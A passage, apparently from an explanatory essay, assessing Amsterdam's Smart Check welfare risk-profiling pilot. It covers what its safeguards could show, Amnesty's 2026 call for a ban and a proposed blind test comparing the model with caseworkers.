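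Amsterdam's safeguards probably spared people some of this harm, because the city found problems during a short pilot rather than after years of use. But the two cities differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which safeguard mattered most. The views of a 15-member council also can't establish what Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients wanted. However, the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which even a right of appeal did little to overcome benefit recipients' opposition to AI in welfare decisions.

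In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026). Smart Check helps the case for a ban, since a careful city couldn't make it work, but it was one model with a label that its own makers distrusted. A fairer test would run a model and caseworkers on the same random sample of applications, and have people check the results without knowing which had raised each flag.
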